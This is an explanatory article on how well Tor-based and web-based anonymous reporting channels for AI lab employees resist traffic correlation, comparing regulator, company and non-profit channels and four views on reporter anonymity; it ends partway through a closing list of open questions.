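# Whether anonymous reporting channels for AI lab staff withstand traffic correlation on Tor

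## How Tor carries a report and what its timing gives away

Tor is a free network of volunteer-run servers, called relays, that people use to reach websites without revealing where they are connecting from. It grew out of research at the US Naval Research Laboratory in the 1990s. It now has more than 6,000 relays, according to *Limitations of the Tor network*, a guide from the makers of Tails, an operating system that sends all its traffic through Tor. Newsrooms use Tor to receive documents from sources, and some channels that let staff at AI developers report dangers anonymously now also run over it.

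How well such a channel protects the reporter, the person who submits a report, depends on who is watching. An observer is anyone who can see some of the traffic, or records of it, and wants to learn who reported. Tor protects well against observers who can watch only one place, but less well against those who can watch two, because it is a low-latency network. Its relays forward traffic almost at once, fast enough for web browsing, so what a reporter sends arrives with largely the same timing pattern.

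### Three routes to the same recipient

Suppose a reporter uses a normal browser to send a 40 MB file of documents through the recipient's website. The browser encrypts the connection with TLS, the protocol behind "https" addresses, so nobody along the way can read the file. But every packet carries the IP addresses of the reporter's connection and the server, because the network needs both to deliver it. The office network or internet provider can usually read the site's name too, since browsers have traditionally sent it unencrypted in the first message of a TLS connection.

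*TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026) sets out a standard that encrypts this first message. Where both browser and site support it, someone watching the network can see which hosting provider the reporter is connecting to, but not which of that provider's sites. Rescorla and colleagues note that the site's name can still leak through an unencrypted address lookup, or through a server address that belongs to one site alone. The recipient also sees the reporter's IP address, whatever the browser encrypts. On this route, one log at either end can be enough to connect a household or an office to the channel.

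Now suppose the reporter visits the same site with Tor Browser. *Tor* (Dingledine, Mathewson and Syverson, 2004), the paper that introduced the network, describes how the software builds a path, or circuit, one relay at a time. The software agrees a key with the first relay, the guard. Through the guard it agrees a second key with a middle relay, and through both of those a third with an exit relay. The laptop then wraps everything it sends in three layers of encryption. Each relay removes one layer, which reveals only where to send the rest. The relays delete their keys when the circuit closes, so someone who later seizes a relay cannot use it to decrypt traffic recorded earlier.

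The office network's operator and the internet provider can see that the laptop is connected to a Tor relay, so they know that someone on that connection is using Tor, but not which site that person is visiting. A bridge, which is an unlisted first relay, can hide the use of Tor as well. The guard's operator sees the reporter's IP address and the next relay. The middle relay's operator sees only the relays on either side. The exit relay's operator sees which site the traffic is going to, and can read the traffic if the site does not use TLS. The recipient sees the exit relay's address and can tell that the visitor is using Tor, because the list of exit relays is public.

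Tor changes the later relays often but keeps the first one, called the guard, for two to three months, according to the Tor Project support page that Hack Liberty's *tor overview* quotes. If it picked a new first relay every time, each visit would add to the reporter's chance of getting one that an observer runs. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services (Extended Version)* that with guards, repeated connections no longer raise that chance. However, a reporter who does get a hostile guard may keep it for months.

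The recipient can also run its site inside Tor as an onion service, with an address ending in ".onion". The site chooses a few relays as introduction points and publishes the list in a directory. The reporter's software picks another relay as the rendezvous point and sends the site its details through one of the introduction points. Each side then builds its own circuit to the rendezvous point. ARTICLE 19 (2021), a free-expression organisation, illustrates a version for lay readers with six relays between the reporter and the site.

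Traffic to an onion service never passes through an exit relay, so no exit operator can see that somebody is visiting the channel. The onion service also hides the site's location. But the recipient's server connects to Tor through its own guard, and the server's internet provider carries all the traffic between the server and that guard.

| Who is watching | Ordinary encrypted website | Same site through Tor | Onion service |
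|---|---|---|---|
| Home or office network, internet provider | Reporter's address, server's address, usually the site's name | Reporter's address, use of Tor | Reporter's address, use of Tor |
| Reporter's guard | Not on this route | Reporter's address, not the site | Reporter's address, not the site |
| Exit relay | Not on this route | The site, not the reporter's address | Not on this route |
| Recipient | The report and the reporter's address | The report and the exit relay's address | The report, without the reporter's address |
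| Every party on the route | Time and volume of the traffic | Time and volume of the traffic | Time and volume of the traffic |

### Why encryption leaves time and volume visible

Encryption hides what a message contains, but anyone who carries the message can still measure its size and when it was sent. The IETF (2024), which writes the internet's technical standards, states in a draft revision of the TLS standard that TLS does not hide the length of the data, although either side can add padding to obscure it. Tor also splits traffic into cells of equal size, 512 bytes in the original design. This hides the size of each packet but not the number of cells. A 40 MB file fills roughly 80,000 cells, and a relay that receives 80,000 cells sends about 80,000 out again.

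A network can blur this pattern by delaying traffic, shuffling it or adding dummy traffic. The older Onion Routing design from which Tor descends called for all of these. Dingledine and colleagues left them out because earlier research and experience suggested that they used too many resources to be practical, and because even constant padding on every link remained open to attack. They also wanted Tor to be fast because an anonymity network hides its users among one another, so a slow network that attracts few people protects each of them less. Mix networks, which delay and reorder messages, accept the lag in order to resist stronger observers. Tor has since added light padding between users and their guards, with an exchange every few seconds, but that is far too little to disguise a 40 MB upload.

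Dingledine and colleagues state in their 2004 paper that Tor does not protect against a "global passive adversary" who sees all the traffic in the network, although theorists usually test anonymity designs against one. They assumed a weaker opponent who watches part of the network, runs or breaks into some of the relays, and can delay or alter traffic. Someone who controls *m* of *N* relays can correlate at most about (*m*/*N*)² of the traffic, because they must control both the first and last relays in a circuit. With 5% of the relays, that is 0.25% of the traffic. However, an opponent who does see both ends of a circuit can confirm the connection "with high probability".

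The one-in-400 figure is reassuring only if the observer has to run relays to watch both ends of the connection. An employer doesn't need relays if its office network carries the reporter's traffic and it manages to obtain the recipient's arrival times. Whoever runs the reporting channel always has those times, since a website's operator can see when visitors connect.

In *A New Threat Model for the Tor Protocol*, Tor developer Mike Perry (2023) has since reworked the threat model, which sets out the attackers and attacks Tor's designers plan for. He criticises the original for treating every match between traffic at the two ends of a connection as perfectly accurate, and hence as not worth defending against. This grouped attacks that work instantly and silently with attacks that need large amounts of data and many separate observations. The new model takes into account how often each attack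 misses its target and how often it points to the wrong person, which matters a great deal for anyone who might be wrongly accused.

Tor still does not defend against someone who can view both the user and either the destination website or the exit relay. The Tor Project, the non-profit that maintains the software, acknowledges this in its support page *Limitations and remaining attacks against Tor's anonymity*, which explains that such an observer can match the timings. Tails says the same limitation applies to any anonymity network fast enough for browsing or instant messaging. It considers virtual private networks (VPNs) weaker still because they do not pass traffic through three independent relays.

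The Tor Project adds that such a match is useful only for checking a suspicion that two particular parties are in contact, and that in most countries it would be easier to get a search warrant based on the suspicion than on the timing. This is less reassuring for a lab employee who files a report than for someone nobody suspects, because the employer may already have a short list of people who had seen the documents.

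### Matching an upload to an arrival

Suppose 400 people at an AI developer had access to the documents in a report. They are the reporter's anonymity set, meaning the people who could still have sent the report given everything an observer knows. The recipient's server logs a 40 MB file that starts to arrive at 21:14:09 and finishes 43 seconds later.

An observer with only the server's log knows when the report came in but still has 400 candidates. Records of the staff's internet connections might show that twelve people used Tor that evening, but that alone is no evidence that any of them sent the report. An observer with both can compare the twelve people's traffic with the report's arrival time. Eleven of the twelve sent a few hundred kilobytes each, while the other sent a little over 40 MB to a Tor relay, starting at 21:14:06.

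Traffic correlation matches traffic seen near the sender with traffic seen near the recipient by comparing their timing and volume. In the example, it shrinks the anonymity set from 400 people to one without breaking any encryption.

The observer could still identify the wrong person. If the records cover only some of the staff's connections, the real reporter may have used a network missing from them, and the person with the matching upload may have been sending unrelated files elsewhere. Such coincidences become more likely as the observer compares more connections. The size of the report matters too. Dingledine and colleagues say an observer can confirm a match if the traffic patterns are distinct enough, and a few lines of text sent through a web form stand out much less than 40 MB.

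### Using Tor, reaching the channel, sending the report

An observer might want to know whether a person used Tor, whether they connected to a particular reporting channel, and whether they sent a particular report. The observer can sometimes answer one of these questions from their records but not the others, and confusing these questions makes Tor look much weaker or much stronger than it is.

Use of Tor is the easiest thing to establish, because Tor was never meant to hide it. Dingledine and colleagues listed concealing who is connected to the network as a non-goal. Being identified as a Tor user can be damaging by itself. After a bomb threat at Harvard, investigators used campus connection logs to narrow the suspects to a single Tor user, who would have been no safer if Tor had hidden the destination perfectly. Perry classes this as a reduction of the anonymity set, not traffic correlation,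 since the logs did not show a match between traffic at two ends.

If a reporting channel is an ordinary website, an observer can often tell whether someone connected to it by reading the site's name or address in a network log. Over Tor, the observer needs traffic correlation or website fingerprinting, which means guessing the site by comparing the traffic pattern on the user's side alone with patterns collected beforehand. Even a correct answer would not show that the person filed a report, because some employees will open a reporting page, read the instructions and leave.

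To tie a person to a specific report, an observer must also link a visit to a submission, using the time of arrival, the size of the file and the direction of the traffic. Perry knows of only one case in which investigators carried out fine-grained traffic analysis of a Tor user, and they began with a suspect. The FBI monitored that person's Wi-Fi, sent a series of messages to the chat account it was investigating, and compared the times of the messages with those of the Wi-Fi traffic. This looks like end-to-end correlation, although Tails says it knows of no real use of that method to identify Tor users. Perry cautions that the method remains prone to error, particularly with people who use Tor heavily, because their other traffic would overlap with the messages anyway.

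Even a correct match does not reveal what the report says. According to the EFF, a digital-rights group, an adversary who controls both the first and the last relay would learn where the traffic came from and where it went, but could not read it if the site used HTTPS. An employer in that position would know that an employee sent 40 MB to the channel at 21:14. To show which documents were in it, the employer would need other evidence, such as a record of who had copied them or the recipient's account of what it received.

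## The reporting channels open to AI lab staff and what each one hides

An employee who sees something dangerous at an AI developer can report it to a regulator, to the company itself or to a charity. Almost all say they accept anonymous reports, but they mean different things by it. Some simply don't ask for a name. Others also say they cannot see, or do not keep, any record of the reporter's IP address. A few run the channel over Tor, so the address never reaches them. Many also accept confidential reports, where they know who the reporter is and promise to protect that person's identity.

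In a 2024 open letter known as "A Right to Warn", a group of current and former AI employees asked companies to set up a "verifiably anonymous process" for raising concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The "verifiably" requirement is hard to meet because a reporter cannot check what a web server logs, though they can check that their own browser is connecting through Tor.

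### Web inboxes that promise to keep no trace

The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, opened its AI Act Whistleblower Tool in November 2025. According to the Commission, anyone with a professional connection to such a developer can submit a report and supporting documents in any EU language. They can then follow the case and answer questions through a secure inbox without giving their name.

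The office has committed to certified encryption and to restricting internal access to reports, according to Pingen's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (2026). *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), adds that three dedicated staff members receive all the reports and need the reporter's consent before sharing identifying information with third parties. AIWI, a non-profit that supports people inside AI companies, advised on the wording of the tool's policies but says it cannot verify the protections in practice.

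These commitments mostly cover what happens after a report arrives. They would stop an official from giving the reporter's name to their employer, but they don't protect against someone watching the reporter's connection. The Commission's description of the tool does not mention Tor. In a normal browser, the local network could usually see the site's name. Latvijas Banka's *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act* gives the tool's address, which contains the words "AI Act whistleblower", so an employer that logs the names of the sites its staff visit could tell what the visit was about. A reporter could instead open the tool in Tor Browser, if the site accepts connections from Tor.

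Latvijas Banka, the Latvian central bank, also points to a second tool with a very similar address, for complaints about AI systems. Anyone can use it, even without a professional connection to the company, but complaints are not anonymous.

The EU tool and OpenAI's staff hotline both appear to run on Integrity Line, a product of the compliance-software company EQS, because both their addresses contain the product's name. EQS advertises that the platform keeps only the report, not the IP address, device fingerprint or other metadata that could lead back to a person. In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) tells staff who report anonymously through the hotline that the company has "no way to access the metadata" that would identify them.

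If both statements are true, a manager at OpenAI who wanted to unmask a reporter could not do so by asking for the hotline's logs, which would otherwise be the easiest place to look. However, EQS still receives the reporter's address, and the reporter has to trust its promise to discard it. The promise also doesn't cover records that other parties keep of the same visit, such as the logs of an office network or a home internet provider. A reporter who used Tor Browser would depend much less on that promise.

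OpenAI's Compliance team manages the line, which takes spoken and written reports. Tor doesn't protect someone who telephones, because the phone company may record the call and a colleague may recognise the voice. The policy also makes an exception for South Korea, where OpenAI says it may need to confirm the identity of someone who reports workplace or sexual harassment. Investigators may ask other anonymous reporters for more information or a meeting, which the reporters can decline.

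Anthropic uses a different vendor, NAVEX. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) explains that anonymous reports go to the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, then Jared Kaplan, or to its president if they concern the officer's conduct. The published policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's safety commitments. Policies that Anthropic had not published cover other kinds of misconduct. AIWI reads the published policy as open to research partners and evaluation organisations as well as staff, though it planned to ask Anthropic about the exact scope.

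Outsiders know less about the other large developers. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) reported in January that xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had yet to publish their whistleblowing policies. The previous July, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) had found a few details, including that Meta had an integrity line and that Alphabet's group-wide code of conduct covered Google DeepMind's employees. It found nothing public from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Without a published policy, a company's staff cannot get independent advice on how well its hotline would hide them, even if the hotline is well designed.

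### What California requires

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to offer an internal channel for anonymous reports. The text, as FindLaw reproduces it, calls for a "reasonable internal process" through which a covered employee may "anonymously disclose" information. The information must indicate either a violation of the state's transparency rules for frontier AI or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk.

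The law covers only certain risks and certain employees. The full text, reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *California SB 53* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of a few kinds of model behaviour, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or escape from the developer's control. A covered employee is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer without those responsibilities who finds such a risk has no right under this provision to use the anonymous process.

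This narrow definition could also weaken anonymity. If a company opened its process only to covered employees, any report would have to come from one of them, so the anonymity set would be small before anyone looked at network traffic. OpenAI seems to have avoided this because, as AIWI points out, its policy does not restrict which employees may use the anonymous line for these concerns.

SB 53 does not define "anonymously", and its chapter on employees has no rule about IP addresses, server logs, outside vendors or Tor. A company could probably argue that a web form with an optional name field meets the requirement, although a court might not call the process reasonable if managers could look up who had sent a report. The law requires the company to share the disclosures and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, except any whom a report accuses. This means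 more people will read the report, and some may recognise the writing or know who worked on the project.

Covered employees can instead take their concerns to the California attorney general's whistleblower hotline. SB 53 offers them confidentiality there and exempts their reports from the state's public records law. From 2027 the attorney general must publish an anonymised, aggregated yearly summary of the reports, without anything that would compromise an employee's confidentiality. But SB 53 provides a right to report anonymously only through the company's own process, and the company may also run the network and the laptop from which the employee reports.

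### Channels that use Tor

New York's attorney general built Tor into its online whistleblower portal. The open-source portal launched on 2 October 2019, according to Orrick's *New York launches online whistleblower submission system* (2019). Another law firm, Lowenstein Sandler, says the portal required users to download Tor software and gave each user a unique code for continuing the conversation later. Requiring Tor protects people who would not have thought of using it. The portal's server never receives a reporter's IP address, so nobody can later obtain it from the attorney general's office through a court order, a hack or a careless employee.

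In September 2026 Attorney General Letitia James invited workers at AI companies to use the portal. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026), a staff report by the local news site FingerLakes1, says workers can file complaints confidentially and without identifying themselves. James's office will also enforce the state's RAISE Act, which from January 2027 requires large developers to disclose their safety measures and report incidents quickly. The article does not mention Tor, and it is unclear whether the portal still requires it after seven years. Without Tor, the portal would offer workers much the same kind of promise as the EU's tool.

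AIWI's service is for people who are not yet sure they have anything to report. In 2025 AIWI's *Third Opinion* page invited staff at leading AI companies to submit a question through a "Tor-based tool", without revealing confidential information. AIWI and the person asking then choose independent experts together, and AIWI puts the question to them and passes back their answers. The announcement, *Launching Third Opinion*, adds that the experts must first commit to confidentiality and that the person asking never has to leave the anonymous platform. If there is time and everyone agrees, the experts may also hold a Delphi round, in which they revise their answers after seeing one another's. AIWI's later description, *AI Whistleblower Support Services*, calls the platform an "anonymous, end-to-end encrypted tool".

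A short question stands out less than a large upload, but the person asking has to connect several times to send the question, agree on the experts and read their response.

AIWI also recommends Tor for contact with other recipients. In *The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*, it tells readers to use Tor Browser for all sensitive whistleblowing research and never to use a work device or work email for it.

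Psst, a non-profit founded in 2024, lets tech workers leave their accounts and information in an encrypted store, then looks for others who have described similar problems. Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reports that Psst's employees did the matching while the organisation developed an algorithm to take over. Lawyers advise the workers at every step. If the matched workers agree, they can go to a journalist, a member of Congress or a regulator as a group, which makes it harder to single out any one of them.

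The wait for a match also means that a regulator may hear from the group months after the first member uploaded an account, whereas an ordinary report arrives almost as soon as it is sent. The date the regulator received the information is therefore weak evidence of when any of them was online. Psst's own server would still have the upload times, if it records them. Psst built its first prototype on Hush Line, an open-source tip line, but Jones does not say whether the platform uses Tor or what it logs.

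The table compares the main channels. "Unclear" means that the descriptions above do not settle the point.

| Channel | Who receives the report | Tor | Promise about identity | How the reporter hears back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act Whistleblower Tool | Three staff members at the AI Office | No mention in the Commission's description | No name needed; no sharing of identity without consent | Secure inbox |
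| New York whistleblower portal | State attorney general | Mandatory at launch in 2019; unclear today | No name needed | Unique code, as of 2019 |
| Internal process under SB 53 | The AI developer | No requirement | "Anonymous", with no definition | Monthly update |
| OpenAI Integrity Line | OpenAI's Compliance team | No mention in the policy | OpenAI has no access to identifying metadata | Messages through the line |
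| Anthropic's line for safety-policy breaches | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the president | Unclear | Anonymous reports through NAVEX | Unclear |
| AIWI's Third Opinion | AIWI, which consults outside experts | Yes, as of 2025 | No name needed; no sharing of questions without consent | Encrypted tool |
| Psst | Psst's staff and lawyers | Unclear | Encrypted storage; workers decide whether to go further | Unclear |

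### Why reporters have to come back

A reporter who leaves no contact details can't be phoned like someone who reports under their own name, so they have to return to the channel to check for a reply. The rules on follow-up mean that there will usually be one.

SB 53 requires the developer to update the reporter every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it has taken. If an investigation lasts six months and the reporter reads each update as it appears, they connect to the channel at least seven times, once to submit the report and six times to read the updates.

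The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it is competent to handle the case, according to Pingen. It then gives feedback within three months, or six in exceptional cases. A reporter who logs in separately to read each of these three messages connects four times, counting the original submission. Any questions from the office would require more connections.

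OpenAI aims to acknowledge misconduct reports within two business days and, absent extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. In some cases, including those involving retaliation and harassment, it may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after closing the investigation. For AI safety concerns, it promises anonymous reporters only that the Compliance team will follow up and tell them when its review has ended. AIWI notes that the policy does not explicitly commit to SB 53's monthly updates, although OpenAI may provide them in practice.

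AIWI had criticised the company's 2024 policy for leaving feedback entirely to its discretion, and it welcomed the new deadlines. They make sense for reporters, who may otherwise take silence to mean that nobody has read their report. Investigators also often need to ask what a document means or where to find more evidence, and OpenAI warns that it may be unable to pursue a report that is too vague. A reporter who never returns is harder to identify, but their report may come to nothing.

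*Beyond the Anonymous Inbox* (Wechta, Kutyłowski and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Whistleblower Directive, which sets rules for reporting channels across the EU, requires a system to restrict submissions to people entitled to make them, meet statutory deadlines and keep records that an auditor can check. A recipient who must prove that it replied on time has to record when the report arrived, and an observer needs that same time to match the report to someone's internet connection.

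Wechta and colleagues propose a system that separates enrolment from reporting and gives each entitled person a pseudonym to report under. It allows "controlled identity disclosure", so somebody could learn who the reporter was under certain conditions. This might make a channel easier to audit and harder to abuse, but it gives the reporter a weaker guarantee of anonymity than a portal that never collects an identity.

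Each time the reporter returns to the channel, an observer also gets another connection time to compare with other records. AIWI warns in its security guide that service providers' logs and network traffic analysis can reveal when and how often someone made contact, even if the messages are encrypted. But the deadlines bind only the recipient, so the reporter can choose when to check for updates. Reading three monthly updates at once takes one connection instead of three, but an investigator who asked a question in the first month waits until the third for an answer.

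## Four answers to whether these channels keep reporters anonymous

A reporter who uses one of these channels leaves traces of several connection times and perhaps one large upload. People who build, study or campaign for such channels disagree about how dangerous that is. Tor's developers think the network protects almost all its users well enough. Some journalists and security researchers think people who use a reporting site are unusually hard to protect. Others think employers usually identify reporters without looking at network traffic. Still others think reporters need legal protection that works even after they are named.

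### Few observers can see both ends

Tor can't stop someone who sees both ends of a connection from matching them, so its developers try to make it unlikely that anyone will see both. The Tor Project's 2014 blog post *Traffic correlation using netflows* explains that they aim to defeat an observer who is looking for suspects in the traffic, not one who already has a suspect and wants to check.

The Tor Project expects the search for an unknown user to be hard because Tor has so many users. More than two million people used it in 2024, according to *Dark web*, an explainer for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (Linow and Muno, 2024). With that many users, even a method that rarely errs on a single comparison could point mostly to the wrong people. The Tor Project acknowledges that some researchers disagree because they think an observer can make the method accurate enough to work on that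 many users. In 2014, the project hoped that the truth lay somewhere in between and that simple changes to Tor's design might make false matches more common.

Short visits also make people less vulnerable to timing analysis, according to isabela and pavel (2024) in *Is Tor still safe to use?*. They were replying for the Tor Project after German journalists reported in September 2024 that police had used timing to identify people behind onion services. They added that newer software makes it harder to discover an onion service's guard, and that the network had removed many suspicious relays since the police operation. In their view, people could still browse the web "securely and anonymously" with Tor Browser. They admitted that a handful of large corporations own most of the internet's infrastructure, which limits what any network running on it can guarantee.

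On this account, most reporters are in a fairly good position, because they connect for only a few minutes, return a few times over the following months, and can choose where to connect from. Many newsrooms accept documents through SecureDrop, which runs on Tor. In 2014, after someone had used hostile relays to attack onion services, the Freedom of the Press Foundation published *How the Tor traffic confirmation attack affects SecureDrop users*, which advised sources never to visit SecureDrop from home or work. The foundation said its precautions would not remove the threat of correlation but would limit what an attacker could learn. If the reporter has no regular link to the connection, even a correct match reveals only where they connected.

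However, the argument from large numbers is weakest when the observer already suspects someone. *81% of Tor users can be de-anonymised by analysing router information*, a 2014 post to a software developers' mailing list, dismissed a newly published matching technique as nearly useless against arbitrary Tor users. But it said the technique might work better for someone who already had a hypothesis, such as that a particular employee of the US National Security Agency (NSA) was in contact with GlobalLeaks, a whistleblowing platform. An AI lab with a short list of suspects would be in a similar position.

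### A reporting site is quiet until someone submits

Daniel Mossbrucker, one of the journalists who broke the story about the German police, thinks reporting sites are more exposed than most. He told Linow and Muno that little usually happens on a whistleblowing platform until a source submits something, and that timing analysis generally works better there than elsewhere.

A busy site hides each visitor among the others. If 300 people are sending files to the same server, its connection to Tor carries all 300 uploads at once, and an observer has to work out whose traffic is whose. If only one person is sending a file, nearly all the traffic is theirs, and the observer knows when the upload started and stopped. Documents make identification easier because, as Linow and Muno point out, sources often send very large files.

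Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a European hackers' association, reviewed some of the documents behind the story. His summary on marx.wtf lists Mossbrucker's point about quiet platforms among the main findings. Marx also stresses that the police technique worked even though the Tor software was functioning properly. If so, better software may make the technique harder to use, but fixing a single bug would not end it. The Tor Project's isabela and pavel differ with Marx on this point, attributing the known case to an outdated chat program.

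Neither Mossbrucker nor Marx thinks people should give up Tor. Marx told Linow and Muno that he saw no evidence of a risk to people who only use Tor Browser, and Mossbrucker called it "still a very secure means of communication". Mossbrucker presumes that only government agencies can carry out timing analysis, because it requires intensive network monitoring. He suggests using a VPN as well as Tor. According to Marx, the known successful attacks all involved onion services or messengers built on them. A reporter visits an onion service but doesn't run one, so these cases are only indirect evidence about the danger to reporters.

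Cryptographers who design whistleblowing systems go further and argue that a channel must hide that a source made contact at all. Eskandarian, Corrigan-Gibbs and colleagues (2019) say in *Express* that Tor and SecureDrop are vulnerable to an adversary who controls certain key points in the network. Their messaging system conceals which journalist a source is writing to, but they saw that this would be useless if only sources and journalists used it, because anyone seen connecting would have to be one or the other. Other people therefore have to send cover traffic, dummy messages that an observer can't tell from real ones.

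Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues (2022), in *CoverDrop*, make the same argument with an example. A prime minister is furious about a leak that must have come from one of 67 civil servants. The head of the security service doesn't need to match traffic, only to look for the one who downloaded Tor and used SecureDrop. To avoid this, the designers built their system into a newspaper's ordinary app, so that every reader's phone sends messages that look the same. In workshops with British news organisations, they also learned that conversations with sources often start on an ordinary channel and then move to a more secure one. An observer who notices the move can infer that the conversation has become important.

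The *CoverDrop* paper assumes an observer who can record all traffic to and from the newspaper and every possible source, and can serve warrants on the companies that carry it. A civil servant who exposes a government could realistically face such an observer, but most employers could not do this much. For the version that the Guardian launched in 2025, *CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) also considers less powerful opponents, such as an organisation that wants to retaliate after someone exposes its wrongdoing. The white paper still assumes that this organisation can monitor all of a suspect's internet traffic.

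The channels for AI staff have no such crowd of readers. A few hundred people at most are likely to open a form for reporting dangerous AI, and many of them will have something to report. If these designers are right, moving the form to an onion service would hide the reporter's address from the recipient but would not solve the more basic problem of having too few other readers to hide among.

### The employer already has a short list

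Two of CoverDrop's designers, Mansoor Ahmed-Rengers and Ross Anderson, had earlier doubted how much any such tool could achieve. *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), which they wrote with colleagues, describes how they set out to build a better technology for leaking documents but changed their minds after reviewing real cases. It concludes that the main constraints are often institutional, and warns against "technical solutionism".

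They see Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the NSA, as an unusual whistleblower because he knew a great deal about surveillance and the agency had tens of thousands of technical staff. In the cases published by Public Concern at Work, a British whistleblowing charity, the employer was more often a medium-sized company or a public body such as a hospital. Usually only a handful of people knew the facts. Sometimes only one person did, and even a perfect anonymity network can't hide that person's identity from the employer.

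Tor has no effect on most of the records that shrink the group further. Suppose 400 people at an AI developer can open a folder of test results, but the report quotes a draft that existed for only two days. If the company's logs show that nine people opened that draft, the anonymity set falls from 400 to nine before anyone looks at network traffic. Printed copies can also help identify the reporter, because some printers leave identifying marks on every page.

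Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues add that using a secure tool can itself expose someone. They criticise newspapers for not explaining this to potential sources. They suggest warning sources that if they are one of six people with access to a document, it may be unwise to contact a journalist through Signal, an encrypted messaging app, if none of the other five ever use it. They say the same of using Tor on a monitored network.

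Mark MacGann, who disclosed more than 100,000 of Uber's records to journalists, also worries about surveillance at work. At a webinar covered by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, he said employers now watch their staff so closely that people could no longer walk out with suitcases full of hard drives and documents, as he had. He concluded that whistleblowers need better technology for staying anonymous, including for delivering and verifying leaks.

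The Cambridge researchers put more hope in strong regulators. After several companies threatened them with legal action for reporting security flaws, they began reporting flaws in payment systems to banking regulators instead of the banks. This protected the researchers and put pressure on the industry to fix the problems. They acknowledge that this approach works only where a regulator is willing to act, and that some regulators may see their job as protecting the industry they supervise.

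### Protection after a name gets out

Advocates of AI whistleblower law seldom discuss Tor. Their proposals mostly concern what happens once an employer knows, or thinks it knows, who made a report. A single badly worded sentence or log file could identify a reporter and leave them unprotected if they had relied on anonymity alone. A legal ban on retaliation would still apply after they were identified.

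*How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, from the legal research institute LawAI, explains how bans on retaliation usually work. An employee whose employer punishes them for a report can sue or complain to a government agency, and may win compensation or their old job back. LawAI prefers clear statutes to protections that judges have developed case by case, because employees need to know whether they are protected before they speak. It also wants the law to cover serious dangers that break no existing rule, and to provide an official place to report them.

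In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the law should target the specific pressures that keep AI staff quiet. Better encryption would not relieve two of these pressures. The first is financial. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The second is broad confidentiality agreements, which deter people even when a court would not enforce them, because employees often don't know they are unenforceable.

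Giving their name can even offer whistleblowers some protection. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) notes that retaliation is easier to see when the public knows who blew the whistle, and that this may deter employers from retaliating. It still recommends that a future AI whistleblower office accept anonymous reports, through an online platform or a lawyer.

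A lawyer can also weaken the link in time between a report and the client's online activity by filing the report some days after they meet, much as Psst's wait for a match does. According to *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide from the AI advocacy group Encode, the US Securities and Exchange Commission accepts anonymous tips from people represented by an attorney. The client must still contact the attorney and trust them with their identity. Encode advises anyone making a confidential report to find out who will have access to it. AIWI recommends taking legal advice before raising a concern with anyone, inside or outside the company, because the protections depend on what the person has already signed and said.

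*CoverDrop*'s designers are less optimistic about the law. They observe that many countries have whistleblower laws, but that these have proved insufficient in many recent cases. Sayidali and colleagues also see gaps, and point out that the bills before Congress mainly help people who have already spoken up.

### Where the answers fit together

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from people talking about different users. The Tor Project is mainly defending the anonymity of someone who browses the web among millions of others, and Mossbrucker and Marx agree that this person is reasonably safe. The Tor Project also grants that an observer can easily match connections when there are only a handful. A reporter using a site with little traffic, on an evening when twelve colleagues also used Tor, is much closer to that second case.

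The doubts about technology in *Snitches Get Stitches* also led fairly directly to CoverDrop. The 2020 paper recommended that a newspaper build any special software for sources into every copy of its app, as CoverDrop does. This removes the risk of a source being the only person in the office with a suspicious program, though it can't help if nobody else knew the secret.

Advocates of stronger laws also use technical protection. Karl Koch, who wrote the article on Congress with Sayidali and Ganz, founded AIWI, which runs a Tor-based service and publishes a security guide. On its policy page, AIWI calls legal protections a "cornerstone" but says they "alone are not sufficient", and asks for a well-equipped EU mailbox to handle reports. In interviews at the Guardian, Hugenroth and colleagues found that sources rarely stay anonymous to the journalist for long, because the journalist has to check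 their claims. A source may therefore need both technology that hides them from their employer and a trustworthy recipient who knows their name.

The 2020 paper's game-theoretic model helps to explain why the two kinds of protection can add up. In the model, a boss's ally decides whether to spend resources on identifying a whistleblower, whom a regulator may be strong enough to protect. In a simplified version, the search is worthwhile if

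(1 − *z*) × *G* > *c*

where *z* is the chance that the regulator can protect the whistleblower, *G* is what the employer gains by punishing them, and *c* is the cost of finding out who they are. Say the gain is 100 and the search costs 30. With a 50% chance of protection, the expected gain is 50, so the employer searches. Raising the chance of protection to 80% cuts the expected gain to 20, and the search no longer pays. Better anonymity that raised the cost to 60 would have the same effect. But if only two people knew the facts, identifying the whistleblower costs almost nothing whichever channel they used, and nearly all the protection has to come from the law.

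### Five questions that remain

The four answers still lead to different advice for anyone who runs a channel or is thinking of using one. The best advice depends on five questions.

1. Who can watch both ends? Mossbrucker presumes that only states can, while CoverDrop's designers also plan for a retaliating organisation that sees all of a suspect's traffic. An employer may need less than either if the reporter uses the office network.

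2. How accurate is the matching? The Tor Project expects many false matches when an observer searches a large crowd. Mossbrucker thinks timing analysis works better on a quiet site, where there is less traffic to confuse it.

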